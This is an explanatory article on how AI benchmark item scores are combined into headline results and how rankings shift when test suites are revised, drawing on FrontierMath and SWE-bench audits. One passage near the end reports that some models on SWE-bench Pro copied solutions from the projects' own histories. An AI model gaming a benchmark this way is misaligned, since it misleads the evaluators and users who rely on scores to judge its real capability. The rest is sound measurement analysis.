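# How item scores are combined into AI benchmark results, and how the results depend on the size of the test suite

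## What a benchmark result is made of

An AI benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems. Its makers collect many problems, run a system on each one, grade the outputs and combine the grades into a single figure, such as 84% correct. Researchers and companies use these figures to compare models and track progress, and the figures also appear in safety documentation and policy debates. Combining the grades usually takes only simple arithmetic, but two reasonable methods can rank the same models in opposite orders. Adding or removing problems can also affect the two methods' results differently.

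An *item* is the smallest unit that gets its own score. It can be a question, a prompt, or a task for an agent (a model that works through a problem in steps, using tools). A *group* is a set of items reported together on one line of the results, such as the algebra questions in a mathematics test or one dataset among several. The *suite* is all the items used to compute one reported result.

Papers on benchmarks use these words differently, and "task" is the most confusing. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024), a task is a whole dataset, which is a group. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), it is a single item. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a task is the entire test, and an item is called a "sample". The meaning of a finding that more tasks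 do not help therefore depends on how its source uses the word. "Evaluation" and "benchmark" are also used interchangeably, according to a footnote in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the European Union.

### From an output to an item score

To produce a benchmark result, an evaluator first gives the model an item and records its output. A grader then turns that output into a score. UK AISI lists the usual kinds of grader in its documentation for Inspect. Some extract a specific answer from the text, and some measure how similar the text is to a reference answer. Others use a second model to judge whether the output fits a description of the ideal answer. A grader can also apply some other test, such as whether the model produced a valid file.

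Many items are scored pass or fail, as 1 or 0. Some allow partial credit, often 0.5, and open-ended answers may be rated on a scale. For ratings, evaluators write a rubric that lists the scoring levels and the criteria for each. Using a language model instead of a person to apply the rubric is called "LLM-as-a-judge".

When some runs end without a score, accuracy depends on whether the evaluator's software includes them in the denominator. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items. The model gets one right and one wrong, the grading code crashes on the third, and the judge model returns an unreadable verdict on the fourth. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because it divides by only the two items with a verdict. If the crash had instead happened while the model was still working, the evaluator could have had unfinished work graded by turning on an option beforehand. If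 the grader then marked that work wrong, accuracy would fall to 1/3. If the model gives an answer in the wrong format, that counts as the model's own failure and the item stays in the denominator. Readers who see only "50%" cannot tell whether it was calculated from two items or four, which is a good reason to publish the counts as well.

Models also give different outputs on different attempts at the same item, so evaluators often repeat each item several times. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains that Inspect reduces all attempts at an item to one score before combining scores across items. The method of reduction can change an item's score considerably. If a model fails an item on its first attempt and solves it on two of the next four, the mean of the five attempts is 0.4, the most common result is 0, and the best result is 1. Inspect uses the mean unless the evaluator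 chooses otherwise, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. Another evaluation program, lm-evaluation-harness, keeps only the first attempt by default, as described in its *scoring and metrics*, so it would record a 0 for the same five attempts.

Evaluators usually depart from the defaults to answer a particular question. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which suits a setting where somebody can check the answers and discard the bad ones. Inspect also offers the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, which is more useful for a system that has to work every time. With *k* = 5, the model in the example scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

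### The score matrix

An evaluator can arrange the item scores in a *score matrix*, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. A column can also represent a group of items, with each cell holding a model's score on that group. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) defines the matrix this way, with datasets as columns and scores between 0 and 1. An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns the matrix into one number per model, or into a ranking.

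The rows also need care, because an agent's score depends on both the model and its *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on the same 15 items from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work. GPT-4o scored 0.667 with its best scaffold and 0.400 with its worst, a difference of four items out of 15. Each combination had only one attempt per item, so some of that gap may be luck, but the same scaffold scored lowest for all three models.

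Hardy and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale, using data from 22 agent benchmarks. They computed a reliability coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the share of score variation that reflects differences expected to persist under new items or conditions. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. It is therefore safest to read a row in an agent benchmark as a result for the pair. They also count GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort as two models, so even a "model" can include a particular setting.

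A small invented matrix is enough to show the common rules at work. Two models attempt four algebra items and two geometry items.

| | Algebra 1 | Algebra 2 | Algebra 3 | Algebra 4 | Geometry 1 | Geometry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The *total* is the sum of a row, which is 4.5 for A and 4 for B. The *average* is the total divided by the number of items, which is 0.75 for A and 0.67 for B. Every item counts equally, so the average's full name is the *item-weighted average* (many papers call it the micro-average).

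The *group-weighted average*, or macro-average, takes the average inside each group first and then averages the groups. Model A scores 1.00 in algebra and 0.25 in geometry, for a result of 0.625. Model B scores 0.50 and 1.00, for a result of 0.75. The item scores are the same as before, but B now leads because the items are weighted differently. An algebra item counts for 1/8 of the result and a geometry item for 1/4, whereas each counted for 1/6 in the item-weighted average. Inspect has a single setting that switches between the two averages, and the item-weighted one is the default. The right choice depends on whether the evaluator wants geometry to matter as much as algebra or only in proportion to its number of items.

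*Headroom* is the distance between a model's score and the maximum. Model A has none in algebra and 0.75 in geometry, so it can improve its score only in geometry.

Zhang and Hardt proposed a distinction for benchmarks between *score-based* (cardinal) and *rank-based* (ordinal) rules. Averages are score-based because they use the size of the scores, so B's wide margin in geometry outweighs A's narrower one in algebra when the groups count equally. Rank-based rules use only the order of the models in each group, so A and B tie with one win each.

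An evaluation often yields several summary figures, so someone also has to choose which to show as the headline result. Inspect displays the first metric of the first score unless the evaluator names another. UK AISI notes that this default shows the wrong figure when, for instance, a grader lists its standard error before its accuracy.

Adding up item scores discards a lot of information. A model can score a total of 4 on six pass-or-fail items in 15 different ways. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare publishing only the aggregate to publishing an exam average without the evidence needed to check the questions. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, on which average scores have kept rising. Nobody can tell from the averages alone whether the models became more capable, the items became too easy to separate them, or the answers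 had leaked into training data. They want item-level results published routinely. The case for this is strong, if only because anyone who has the full matrix can recompute the result under a different rule.

### These items, or items like them

Model B's average of 0.67 can be a measure of its accuracy on these six items alone or an estimate of its accuracy on the much larger set of algebra and geometry problems that the six resemble. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. Evaluators often report one figure without making clear which they mean, according to *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 overview of a longer publication on evaluation statistics.

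The mathematics of the wide claim is in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, asks the reader to suppose that the items in a suite are random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of items. The score on item *i* then has two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the score the model would average on that item over endless attempts, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the attempt it actually made, which is zero on average. The narrow claim is about the mean of $x_i$ over the $n$ items in the suite. The wide claim is about $\mu$, the mean of $x$ over the whole super-population:

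$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[x]$$

The plain average of the observed scores estimates both, which is probably why people confuse them, but the uncertainty differs. For the narrow claim, the only uncertainty comes from the random variation $\epsilon_i$, which repeated attempts average out, so the estimate can be made as precise as needed even with six items. For the wide claim, the six items may also happen to be easy ones, and repeating them can't rule that out.

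Under the narrow claim, the number of items is therefore part of the definition of what the evaluator measures. Adding a seventh item makes a different test, and its result measures something different from the old one. Under the wide claim, the number of items is a sample size. Adding items drawn in the same way doesn't change what the evaluator is estimating, but it tends to bring the estimate closer to the true value and to reduce its standard error (the usual measure of how far an estimate may be off).

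The condition "drawn in the same way" matters for tests such as MGSM, which covers grade-school mathematics. Its 2,500 items are translations of 250 questions, and Miller treats each question with its translations as one cluster. A model that fails a question in one language may well fail it in another, so MGSM is effectively a smaller sample of grade-school mathematics than the number of items in the fixed test.

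In NIST's analysis of 22 models, the uncertainty intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly on the questions in the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. It also compared two groups of items from the BIG-Bench Hard suite, word problems about simple tables and questions about whether logical arguments are valid. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the table problems, their results varied less between attempts at the same item and more between items. Presumably, new items would improve an estimate of generalized accuracy more for the table problems, while repeated attempts would help relatively more for the logic problems.

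People usually care about the wide claim, which assumes that the items were drawn at random from a defined population. This is rarely strictly true, because benchmark makers write, collect or filter their items. Hardy and colleagues add that even if a result carries over to new items built in the same way, this does not establish that the benchmark represents real-world use.

### What can change a result

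A published result can change even when the models do not. The people who maintain a suite can add new items, delete or correct faulty ones, or include near-copies of existing ones. They can also keep every item and change the weights, as in the move from the item-weighted to the group-weighted average that put B ahead of A. Finally, they can change which models are compared. Adding a model does not affect the other models' averages, but under some rank-based rules, adding a third model can reverse the order of the first two.

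In practice, these changes often happen together. If the maintainers delete Geometry 2 from the small matrix and keep the group-weighted average, the weight of Geometry 1 doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, so one edit changes both the items and the weights. Some designers deliberately change both the items and the rule. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a method that selects different items for different models and replaces the average with an ability estimate that accounts for each item's characteristics. When such a method produces a new ranking, only a separate comparison can show how much of the difference came from the selection and how much from the rule.

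## Totals and averages when items are added or removed

The simplest change to a suite is one extra item. Suppose a model has taken $n$ items, with total $T$ and average $m = T/n$, and then scores $s$ on a new one. Its total becomes $T + s$, and its average becomes

$$m' = \frac{nm + s}{n+1} = m + \frac{s-m}{n+1}$$

The average moves toward the new score, but only by $1/(n+1)$ of the distance between them. Deleting an item has the opposite effect. The total falls by the model's score on that item, and the average moves away from that score:

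$$m' = \frac{nm - s}{n-1} = m + \frac{m-s}{n-1}$$

As long as scores cannot be negative, a new item never lowers a total. An average rises only if $s$ is greater than $m$. A half-solved item therefore adds 0.5 to every model's total, but it raises the average of a model at 0.3 and lowers the average of a model at 0.9. (All of this assumes that every item counts equally. With unequal weights, the size of the move also depends on the new item's weight.)

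For a batch of $k$ new items on which the model averages $a$, the same algebra gives

$$m' = m + \frac{k(a-m)}{n+k}$$

If a model solves 80 of 100 items and then 15 of 50 harder ones, its total rises from 80 to 95 items solved, but its average falls from 80% to 63.3% of the suite. Its average on the new items is 0.3, which is 0.5 below its earlier average, so the overall average changes by 50 × (−0.5)/150.

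Suppose instead that the maintainers start with the original 100 items and delete the 20 that the model failed. The total stays at 80 and the average rises to 100%, although the model is the same in all three cases.

### A total with a fixed bar

An evaluator who wants a total that can go down as well as up can subtract a constant $c$ from each item score before adding:

$$S_c = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - c) = T - nc = n(m - c)$$

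A new item raises $S_c$ only if its score is above $c$, a threshold that is the same for every model and does not change when the suite changes. The plain total is the special case $c = 0$. A new item raises the average only if its score is above the model's current average, so that threshold differs between models and rises as a model improves. With $c = 0.5$, the example works out as follows.

| Suite | Solved | Total | Average | Total of (s − 0.5) |
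|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 items | 80 | 80 | 80% | 30 |
| 50 harder items added | 95 | 95 | 63.3% | 20 |
| 20 failed items deleted from the original | 80 | 80 | 100% | 40 |

The value of $c$ needs a justification. For multiple-choice questions with four options, $c = 0.25$ is a natural choice because a model that guesses at random then has an expected result of zero, regardless of the number of questions. Under the plain total, the same model gains a quarter of a point per question on average, so on a long enough test it would outscore a good model that took a short one.

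With a fixed bar, deleting a failed item still raises the result by $c$. The result also grows with the size of the suite for any model that averages above the bar, so a reader who doesn't know $n$ can't tell much from a figure of 30.

### When every model takes the same items

If two models have taken the same $n$ items, the total and the average always rank them the same way. $T_A > T_B$ holds exactly when $T_A/n > T_B/n$, because dividing both totals by the same positive number keeps their order. The fixed-bar total also gives the same ranking, because it subtracts the same $nc$ from both totals. The choice among these rules does affect how a model's score changes from one version of a suite to the next.

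New items can still change the leader. Suppose Model A leads Model B by $L$ in total, and B outscores A by an average of $d$ on each of $k$ new items. The new lead is $L - kd$, so B overtakes once

$$k > \frac{L}{d}$$

If A leads B by 4 points in total score and B gains 0.2 points on A with each new item, 20 new items produce a tie and any more put B ahead. This number does not depend on the size of the original suite. A's lead in averages is $(L - kd)/(n+k)$, where $L$ is A's original lead in total score, $d$ is B's gain per new item, and $n$ and $k$ are the numbers of original and new items. It changes sign at the same point as the lead in totals.

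The original size does matter to someone who knows only the percentages, because a lead of 4 percentage points is 4 items in a suite of 100 and 40 items in a suite of 1,000. B would need more than 200 such items to overturn the larger lead.

Items on which the two models tie can't change their order, but they shrink the gap between the averages. If the maintainers add 100 tied items to a suite of 100, a lead of 4 points becomes a lead of 2. A reader who sees only the leaderboards from before and after the change might think B was catching up.

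### When models take different items

Totals and averages can rank two models differently when the models are scored on different numbers of items. Suppose Model A attempted 60 items of a 100-item suite and solved 54, while Model B attempted all 100 and solved 80. If the evaluator drops A's missing items, A leads on the average by 90% to 80%, but B leads on the total by 80 to 54. If the evaluator scores the missing items as zero, A's average falls to 54% and B leads on both.

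Neither figure is A's score on the full 100 items, which could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. A would outscore B only if it solved at least 27 of the 40 items it was not scored on. Comparing the models on the 60 items they share requires item-level results, because the published figures don't show which 20 items B failed. B could have solved between 40 and 60 of the shared items, or 67% to 100%, and A's 90% falls within that range.

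The best treatment depends on why the items are missing. If chance alone decided which 60 items A took, 90% is a fair estimate of its average on all 100, though less certain than a score from the full set. If A ran out of time on the hard items, 90% is too high an estimate. If the evaluator's network failed, scoring the missing items as zero lowers A's result for a fault that wasn't A's.

All of these situations arise in practice. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The notes to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describe several models whose runs went wrong. Gemini 3 Pro never completed 3 of the 48 problems, despite at least ten retries on each, and Epoch AI marked them as wrong. Its published score of 19% is 9 of 48. Dropping the three problems would have raised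 the score to 20%, and solving all three would have raised it to 25%.

Network errors and timeouts affected 8 of Grok 4's 48 problems, and Epoch AI sent these straight to grading, which usually marks them wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem. In principle it could have scored as high as 19%, or nine problems. That is unlikely for a model that solved at most one of the other 40, but the published margin of ±2% does not account for the uncertainty from the eight affected problems.

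For DeepSeek-V3.2, Epoch AI drew a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers and retried each one until it finished. This is the safest of the three treatments for an average, because random selection does not skew the sample toward easy or hard problems, and the only drawback is a larger standard error. Totals would still not be comparable, because one would be out of 100 problems and the other out of 290.

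Coverage also varies on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in open-source software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its systems. OpenAI reported GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though it used all 500 for later models. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, OpenAI also ran o3 and o4-mini on 477 tasks, citing "infrastructure challenges". Suppose a model solves 358 of 477, which is 75%. Its score on all 500 could be from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves. That range of nearly five points is wide, given that the best published score rose by only six points in the half-year before February 2026.

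When two models are tested on different items from a suite, one can lead on every part of the suite and still score lower overall. Suppose model A solves 9 of 10 easy items and 30 of 100 hard ones, while model B solves 80 of 100 easy items and 2 of 10 hard ones. A leads by 90% to 80% on the easy items and by 30% to 20% on the hard ones, but overall A solves 39 of 110 items and B solves 82 of 110. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It cannot happen when both models are tested on the same items, because the model that solves more items in each part also solves more in total.

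### Geometric and harmonic means

The average so far has been the arithmetic mean. Two alternatives give more influence to low scores. The geometric mean $G$ is the $n$-th root of the product of the scores, and the harmonic mean $H$ is $n$ divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)^{1/n} \qquad\qquad H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/s_i}$$

Each is an ordinary average in disguise. The logarithm of $G$ is the average of the logarithms of the scores, and the reciprocal of $H$ is the average of their reciprocals. The earlier update formula therefore carries over:

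$$\log G' = \log G + \frac{\log s - \log G}{n+1} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{H'} = \frac{1}{H} + \frac{1/s - 1/H}{n+1}$$

A new score raises the geometric mean only if it is above $G$, and it raises the harmonic mean only if it is above $H$. For positive scores that are not all equal, $H < G < m$, so a new score can raise both of these means while lowering the arithmetic mean. For example, a model with group scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an arithmetic mean of 0.75, a geometric mean of 0.68 and a harmonic mean of 0.60. If the maintainers add a group on which it scores 0.70, the arithmetic mean falls to 0.74, while the geometric mean rises to 0.69 and the harmonic mean to 0.62.

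A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. The harmonic mean is then undefined, because its formula divides by zero, but by convention it is usually set to zero too. With pass-or-fail items, a model that failed even one would score zero, so these means make sense only for groups of items or for items with graded scores. Even then, very low scores have a large effect. Raising one group's score from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the geometric mean as much as raising another's from 0.4 to 0.8, because both changes double a score.

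In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) took the leaderboards of four suites of language tests from May 2021 and recomputed the overall scores without using the arithmetic mean, which they argued is the wrong way to summarise rates. Human test-takers moved from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Shavrina and Malykh concluded that models had not yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE, contrary to what the leaderboard showed.

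On SuperGLUE, the model DeBERTa ranks above humans by the leaderboard's arithmetic mean but below them by the recomputed geometric and harmonic means. This reversal comes from a change in coverage. The leaderboard's means, 90.3 for DeBERTa and 89.8 for humans, cover eight groups, while the recomputed means cover ten because they include two diagnostic groups. Over those ten groups, the arithmetic mean of the printed scores also puts humans first, by 89.4 to 88.3. Over the original eight, the geometric mean keeps DeBERTa first, by 89.9 to 89.1, and so does the harmonic mean. DeBERTa led by 4 points in total on the eight groups, but humans led by nearly 16 on the two diagnostic groups, so adding those two reverses the ranking under any of the three means. The same may be true of GLUE, but the printed table shows only eight of its eleven groups, too few to check.

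Shavrina and Malykh also encountered a missing human score on XTREME, a multilingual suite. Nobody had measured humans on sentence retrieval, and the table has a placeholder of 0.00001 in that cell. The human average of 93.3 covers the other three task groups. Counting the missing score as zero would have lowered the average to 70.0, below the leading model's 81.1. The published geometric mean of 93.2 also excludes the placeholder, and would have been 1.7 with it included.

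The argument about rates is weaker than it first appears. The harmonic mean of accuracies is the overall success rate when somebody needs the same number of correct answers from every group and keeps trying new items until they have them. If they instead attempt the same number of items from every group, which is much closer to how people run benchmarks, the overall success rate is the arithmetic mean. A better reason to use the geometric or harmonic mean is a judgement that strength in one area should not make up for weakness in another.

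### The median

The median is the middle score, or the mean of the middle two when there is an even number of scores. For pass-or-fail items it is nearly useless, because it is 1 whether a model solves 51% of them or 99%. The median of group scores is more informative, and it is less sensitive to extreme scores than a mean is. If a model has group scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, its arithmetic mean and median are both 0.6. Adding a sixth group with a score of 0 lowers the arithmetic mean to 0.5 and the geometric mean to 0, but the median only to 0.55. A sixth score of 0.5 would lower the median by the same amount.

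That resistance has drawbacks. Shavrina and Malykh left the median out of their comparison because suites often have only about ten groups, so competing systems can end up with the same median. A more surprising problem appears when maintainers merge two suites, as in the following example, where both models are tested on the same items.

| | Suite 1 | Median | Suite 2 | Median | Median after merging |
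|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Model A has the higher median on each suite but the lower median when the two are merged. Sorted from lowest to highest, A's merged scores are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, and B's are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The median of each small suite doesn't reflect how badly A did on its worst item or how well B did on its best one. In the merged suite, A's two zeros pull its median down to 0.2, while B's two scores of 0.9 pull its median up to 0.4.

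Totals and arithmetic means cannot behave this way when the models take the same items. If A's total is higher by $L_1$ on one suite and $L_2$ on the other, it is higher by $L_1 + L_2$ on the merged one. The same argument works for the geometric mean with logarithms and for the harmonic mean with reciprocals, provided that no score is zero. In the table, the arithmetic mean puts B first on both suites and on the merged one. With medians, combining or splitting suites may change the ranking even though no item or score has changed.

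### FrontierMath and SWE-bench after their audits

In practice, revisions usually remove some items and correct others. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it removed 7 of the 50 problems and corrected 12 others. Two of the remaining 43 are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models only on the private ones, so the denominator of a Tier 4 score fell from 48 to 41, and each problem is now worth 2.4 percentage points instead of 2.1.

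Correcting faulty problems tends to raise scores, because models usually lose points they deserved on those problems. This seems to have happened with FrontierMath. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, the audit raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three experts on each, and published a filtered set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set with Agentless, the best open-source scaffold at the time, double that scaffold's previous score. Most of the gain presumably came from removing unfair tasks.

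The filter missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one particular implementation, so other correct solutions failed. In one task, the tests required a function with a name that the problem description never mentioned.

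The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were all hard for o3. Across the whole suite, the audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. It could not have found a fault that made a task too easy for o3, because o3 would have solved that task every time and the task would not have been audited.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and did not publish scores on a cleaned version, which would have been hard to interpret anyway. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks, and the maintainers then delete the 82 faulty ones. A model that had solved none of the 82 would rise from 80% to 95.7%, while a model that had solved 31 of them would rise only to 88.3%. The number 31 is realistic. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which made OpenAI suspicious, and it found signs that the model had seen material about the tasks in training.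 Deleting the faulty tasks would therefore give the higher score to the model that owed less of its original score to memory.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, says that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. A parallel review by five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong based on an audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This range is lower partly because it counts only tasks that a model can't solve, whereas OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. Lenient tests were the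 main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review.

Some errors in SWE-bench Pro raise scores and others lower them, so nobody can predict from the overall score how removing the faulty tasks would change it. The best model solved 587 of the 731 public tasks, or 80.3%. If the maintainers deleted the 200 tasks from the agent review, its score on the remaining 531 could be anywhere from 72.9% to 100%. With the engineers' longer list, the range would be 70.1% to 100%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped it because some models were copying solutions from the projects' own histories.

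### Results given as a number of problems solved

In mathematics, results are often reported as totals, such as the number of open problems a model has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom object to such announcements because the companies rarely say how many problems the model tried. They call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Trying more problems can raise such a total but never lower it, so failing another thousand would leave it unchanged.

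For example, OpenAI announced results on ten problems in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company admitted failing on other problems but did not say how many. OpenAI's October release was more informative. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports 722 manuscripts, three of them since withdrawn, from a model that had tried about 4,000 problems, which suggests a success rate of at most 18%. The real rate may be much lower, because the manuscripts fall into 372 families and several may concern the same problem.

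FrontierMath Erdős has a denominator fixed in advance at 68 conjectures, which Bloom chose. All were posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős and were unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check a proof. Each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none.

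Even with a fixed denominator, the number of problems solved depends on whose solutions count and under what conditions. GPT-6 Astra's benchmark score was 2 out of 68. It also disproved a third conjecture in the benchmark run, but at a cost of $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. After further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, it had solved 5 of the 68 at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems of every kind had solved 17 by 29 October.

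Repeated attempts can raise a count too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports earlier runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in a web app and six on Epoch AI's usual scaffold. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, though the change of setup may explain part of the increase. Pooling results from several systems has a similar effect. In the second round of First Proof, a test with ten unpublished research problems, four AI systems together earned passing grades on seven. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best single model passed six or seven.

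The choice of items also affects a count. Three of the 68 Erdős conjectures concern the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and there is one conjecture for each. Proving any one would disprove the other two, so a single proof could add three to a model's total.

### Which comparisons survive a revision

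Two scores are directly comparable when the models took the same version of the test under the same conditions. On the corrected Tier 4, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, both with Epoch AI's standard scaffold and maximum reasoning effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That comparison is sound, apart from chance variation in a single run on 41 problems. A maintainer can make older models comparable by rerunning them on the new version, as Epoch AI has done for some.

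Comparing an old percentage with a new one is much riskier. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems in the first version, or 31%. The seven deletions alone could have moved that score anywhere from 8 of 41 (19.5%) to 15 of 41 (36.6%), depending on how many of the seven it had solved. With the corrections as well, the score could reach 27 of 41, or 66%, if all twelve corrected problems are private and the model would solve every one.

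Sometimes these limits are still narrow enough to support a comparison. The Decoder's article on Claude Fable 5 compares the model's 88% with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, without saying which version of the test Opus took. If Opus took the old version, it solved at most 4 of 48 problems. Even if none of those four had been deleted and Opus could solve all twelve corrected problems, it would reach only 16 of 41, or 39%. The claim that Fable 5 did much better therefore still holds, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

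With item-level results, an evaluator can compare the models on only the problems that did not change. Tier 4 has 31 of these, and at least 29 of them are private. If a revision only adds items, a model's old total is a minimum for its new total, as long as its results on the old items stand. For example, a model that solved 80 of 100 items will score at least 80 of 150, or 53.3%, on the longer suite.

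How maintainers repair an item also affects whether scores stay comparable. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In one, only the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI could regrade the stored answers, which treats every model alike. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so the old answers were unusable. Epoch AI reran that problem only for models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. This was a sensible way to limit the reruns, but it gave weaker models no chance to gain the extra 2.1 points. A change in test conditions can also break a comparison, even when the problems stay the same. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) to work with on FrontierMath, but reran only a selection of recent, strong models.

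FrontierMath Erdős will need a different kind of revision as solutions appear in the training data of new models. Epoch AI plans for this by letting evaluators remove the conjectures solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This filter deals with leaked solutions, but it also removes the conjectures that earlier models solved. If an evaluator removed all 17 conjectures solved by late October, GPT-6 Astra's score would fall from 2 of 68 to 0 of 51, level with the four models it had beaten. A newer model that solved 3 of the 51 would then lead Astra by 3 to 0, which would be good evidence that it can solve problems Astra could not solve within the same budget. The newer model's 5.9% would not be comparable with Astra's original 3%, because the 51 remaining conjectures are the ones nobody had solved by late October.

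## Weights for groups of items and near-duplicates

Every average contains weights, even if nobody chose them. Suppose a suite has $G$ groups and a model averages $m_g$ on group $g$. Its result is

$$R = \sum_{g=1}^{G} W_g\, m_g \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_{g=1}^{G} W_g = 1$$

where $W_g$ is the share of the result that comes from group $g$. In a group-weighted average, every $W_g$ is $1/G$. In an item-weighted average, $W_g$ is $n_g/n$, the number of items in the group divided by the number in the suite. The weights then depend on how many items the makers happened to write or collect for each topic. If the maintainers add $k$ items to one group, its share rises to $(n_g+k)/(n+k)$ and every other group's share falls.

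In this example with 900 easy items and 100 hard ones, a different model ranks first under each average, as with the algebra and geometry items.

| | Easy items (900) | Hard items (100) | Item-weighted | Group-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 20% | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| Model B | 85% | 50% | 81.5% | 67.5% |

A leads by 5 points on the easy items and B leads by 30 on the hard ones, so A comes first overall only if the easy group has more than 6/7 (about 86%) of the weight. Item-weighting gives the easy group 90%, which puts A first. If the maintainers add 50 hard items and both models keep the same success rates within each group, A and B tie at exactly 80%. With another 50, B leads by 78.6% to 77.3%. Under group-weighting, the hard group still has half the weight after these additions, and the extra items only make its average more precise.

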